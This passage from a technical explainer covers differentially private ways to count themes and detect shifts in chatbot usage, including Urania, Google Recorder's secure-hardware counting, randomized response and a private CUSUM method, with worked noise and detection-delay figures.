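*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) compares Urania with a simplified version of Clio, because Anthropic has not published Clio's code. An attacker trying to tell whether a specific sensitive conversation was in the data scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gap is modest, and 0.58 may overstate how much the real Clio reveals, because the simplified version has no final audit. In one evaluation, language models chose Urania's descriptions up to 70% of the time, perhaps because descriptions based on common keywords are more focused. With stronger privacy, however, Urania formed fewer and less precise clusters and covered fewer topics.

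The keyword list is the main weakness for detecting drift. If the list does not contain "goblin", no description will mention goblins, however common they become. One version of Urania lets a model propose new keywords from the private conversations and keeps only those that pass a noisy test of how many conversations share them. Knop and Liu list continuous operation, where new conversations keep arriving, as future work.

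### Counting inside secure hardware

Google has also put a private topic counter into Recorder, a Pixel phone app that transcribes speech. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how it works. If a user opts in, the phone encrypts some transcripts and uploads them. Only approved programs can decrypt them, and only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the server's owner cannot look into. There, a small language model assigns each transcript to a topic, and software counts the transcripts in each topic and adds noise to the counts. Google receives only the noisy counts. In the published example, ε is 1, and the privacy guarantee covers all of a user's transcripts together.

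The developers can change the model's question as often as they like, because the noise protects each user whatever the question is. Even a question designed to single out a person would not reveal that person's answer. Outsiders can inspect the code and verify that the hardware is running it, although Lagzdin and Ramage mention known weaknesses in current secure hardware.

A chat assistant could use the same design for its theme counts, and the classifier questions from earlier would fit it well. But the protection would be narrower, because a cloud assistant's servers must read each prompt to answer it, whereas Recorder's transcripts come from a phone. Secure hardware would only ensure that the monitoring copy is used for nothing else.

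### What the noise costs in delay

Cummings, Krehbiel and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Change-Point Detection*, describe the standard way to make a number private. The operator adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, with this scale:

scale = largest change that one record can cause ÷ ε

The standard deviation of the noise is 1.41 times its scale. One response can change the count of a theme by at most one, so when ε is 1, the scale is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.41 and a variance of 2. The hourly count already has a variance of 10, and variances add, so the formal guarantee raises the total standard deviation only from √10 to √12, or from 3.2 to 3.5.

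This arrangement, known as central privacy, requires users to trust the operator with the exact data. Under local privacy, each user's device adds noise before sending anything. A simple method is randomized response, in which the device reports whether the theme appeared but is programmed to give the wrong answer at random, 27% of the time when ε is 1. In a normal hour, 100,000 devices then report about 26,899 mentions, nearly all of them false. After the tenfold jump, they report about 26,940. This total typically varies by about 140 in either direction, so the increase of 41 or 42 is too small to distinguish from chance. When the operator corrects for the wrong answers, the estimated number of real mentions has a standard deviation of about 303.

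The table compares the approaches for a single theme, at a rate of one false alarm every 8,300 hours. The delays are approximate and apply to a method that accumulates evidence over time, such as CUSUM.

| Noise, with ε at 1 | Standard deviation of the hourly count | Delay after a shift to 15 | Delay after a shift to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 8 hours | 1 hour |
| Central, one theme per response | 3.5 | 10 hours | 1 hour |
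| Central, up to five themes per response | 7.7 | 37 hours | 1 hour |
| On each device | 303 | 7.6 years | 8.5 days |

*Locally private online change point detection* (Berrett and Yu, 2021) proves that the detection delay under local privacy grows with 1/ε² when ε is small, and that no method can do much better. Halving ε to 0.5 would lengthen the 8.5-day delay to over a month. More data can shorten the delay. If each of the 125 million responses an hour generated a report, the tenfold jump would stand out by about ten standard deviations within the hour. Local noise makes most sense where the model runs on the user's phone, since a cloud operator already holds the text.

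### Spending the budget over themes and hours

With central noise, the amount of noise needed becomes a problem when the operator publishes many counts. If one response could raise all 5,000 themes and so change all 5,000 counts, keeping the total ε at 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 7,000. A cap of five themes per response, like Urania's limit of five keywords, reduces this to about 7.

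Laplace noise also produces extreme values more often than the counts themselves do, so keeping false alarms to one a month across 5,000 themes would require raising the hourly trigger from 30 mentions to about 83. The tenfold jump would still set off an alarm in a little over an hour on average. A threefold rise, which takes 1.9 hours to detect without noise, would take about five years to detect on a chart that tests each hour separately. A method that accumulates evidence across hours would detect it in about six hours.

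Repeated counts use up the privacy budget when the same person appears in many of them. If an operator promises each user an ε of 1 per day and may sample the same user every hour, it can use only 1/24 of that budget on each hourly count. The noise then has a standard deviation of 34, and the tenfold jump is just 2.6 standard deviations. It is better to sample each person at most once a day, for instance by randomly assigning everyone an hour. Each person then affects only one hourly count, which can use the whole daily budget. The running example needs 2.4 million responses a day, which a service with a billion weekly users can easily supply. Someone sampled every day still accumulates a total ε of 30 over a month.

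### A private version of CUSUM

An operator who only needs to know when an alarm goes off can use far less of the privacy budget. Cummings and colleagues, who published the first private methods for detecting changepoints, built on a technique that compares a stream of noisy results with a noisy threshold and stops at the first result above it. All the "no alarm yet" answers and the final alarm together use a single ε, however many hours pass. Restarting the detector after the alarm uses another ε.

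Xie and Zhang combined this technique with CUSUM. Their procedure, DP-CUSUM, works as follows, where Δ is the most that changing one observation can change its log-likelihood ratio:

1. Before monitoring begins, draw Laplace noise with a scale of 2Δ/ε and add it to the alarm limit b. This noise stays the same throughout.
2. After each observation, update the ordinary CUSUM.
3. Add fresh noise of the same scale to a copy of the CUSUM.
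4. Raise the alarm if the noisy copy reaches the noisy limit. Otherwise discard the copy and continue.

The method works because changing one observation moves the CUSUM by at most Δ, no matter how many observations follow. The privacy guarantee covers the time of the alarm but not an hourly chart of the CUSUM, so the operator would have to keep that chart inside the protected system.

The operator can apply the same reasoning to hourly counts. One response changes a count by at most one, which moves the CUSUM by at most log(λ₁/λ₀), where λ₀ and λ₁ are the normal and new rates. This limit is 0.41 for a monitor tuned to detect 15 mentions an hour and 2.3 for one tuned to detect 100. A monitor tuned to a larger jump needs more noise because each mention can move the CUSUM further.

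Strong privacy raises the limit because the monitor draws new noise every hour. Over thousands of quiet hours some of those draws will be very large, and the limit has to lie above nearly all of them. Xie and Zhang prove this bound, where h is ε/(2Δ) or 1, whichever is smaller:

average run length ≥ e^(hb − 2) / (4(b + 1)²)

When ε is at least 2Δ, h is 1, and for very long run lengths the private version is about as fast as ordinary CUSUM. When ε is below 2Δ, the noise dominates, and halving ε roughly doubles the limit. The table shows the limits that guarantee an average run length of 8,300 hours in the running example, along with the approximate delays.

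| Privacy | Limit when tuned to 15 | Delay after a shift to 15 | Limit when tuned to 100 | Delay after a shift to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 8 hours | 9 | 1 hour |
| ε = 1 | 18 | 17 hours | 100 | 1 hour |
| ε = 0.1 | 185 | 7 days | 1,225 | 9 hours |

The bound is conservative, so a limit based on simulation would be lower and the delays shorter. In Xie and Zhang's simulations, which averaged 10,000 runs for each setting, the delay was close to that of ordinary CUSUM once ε reached 2Δ. DP-CUSUM was also much faster than the 2018 method, which adds two to four times as much noise. Like ordinary CUSUM, it requires the operator to know the rates before and after the change. Nobody has yet shown whether a better method exists for small ε.

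The privacy guarantee protects a single observation, here one response. Someone who contributes 50 responses before the alarm has a weaker guarantee, 50ε. A monitor with few false alarms may run for a year, so protecting a whole person at the stated ε would require sampling each user at most once in that time. The hourly samples add up to 876 million responses a year, so the assistant would need about a billion users.
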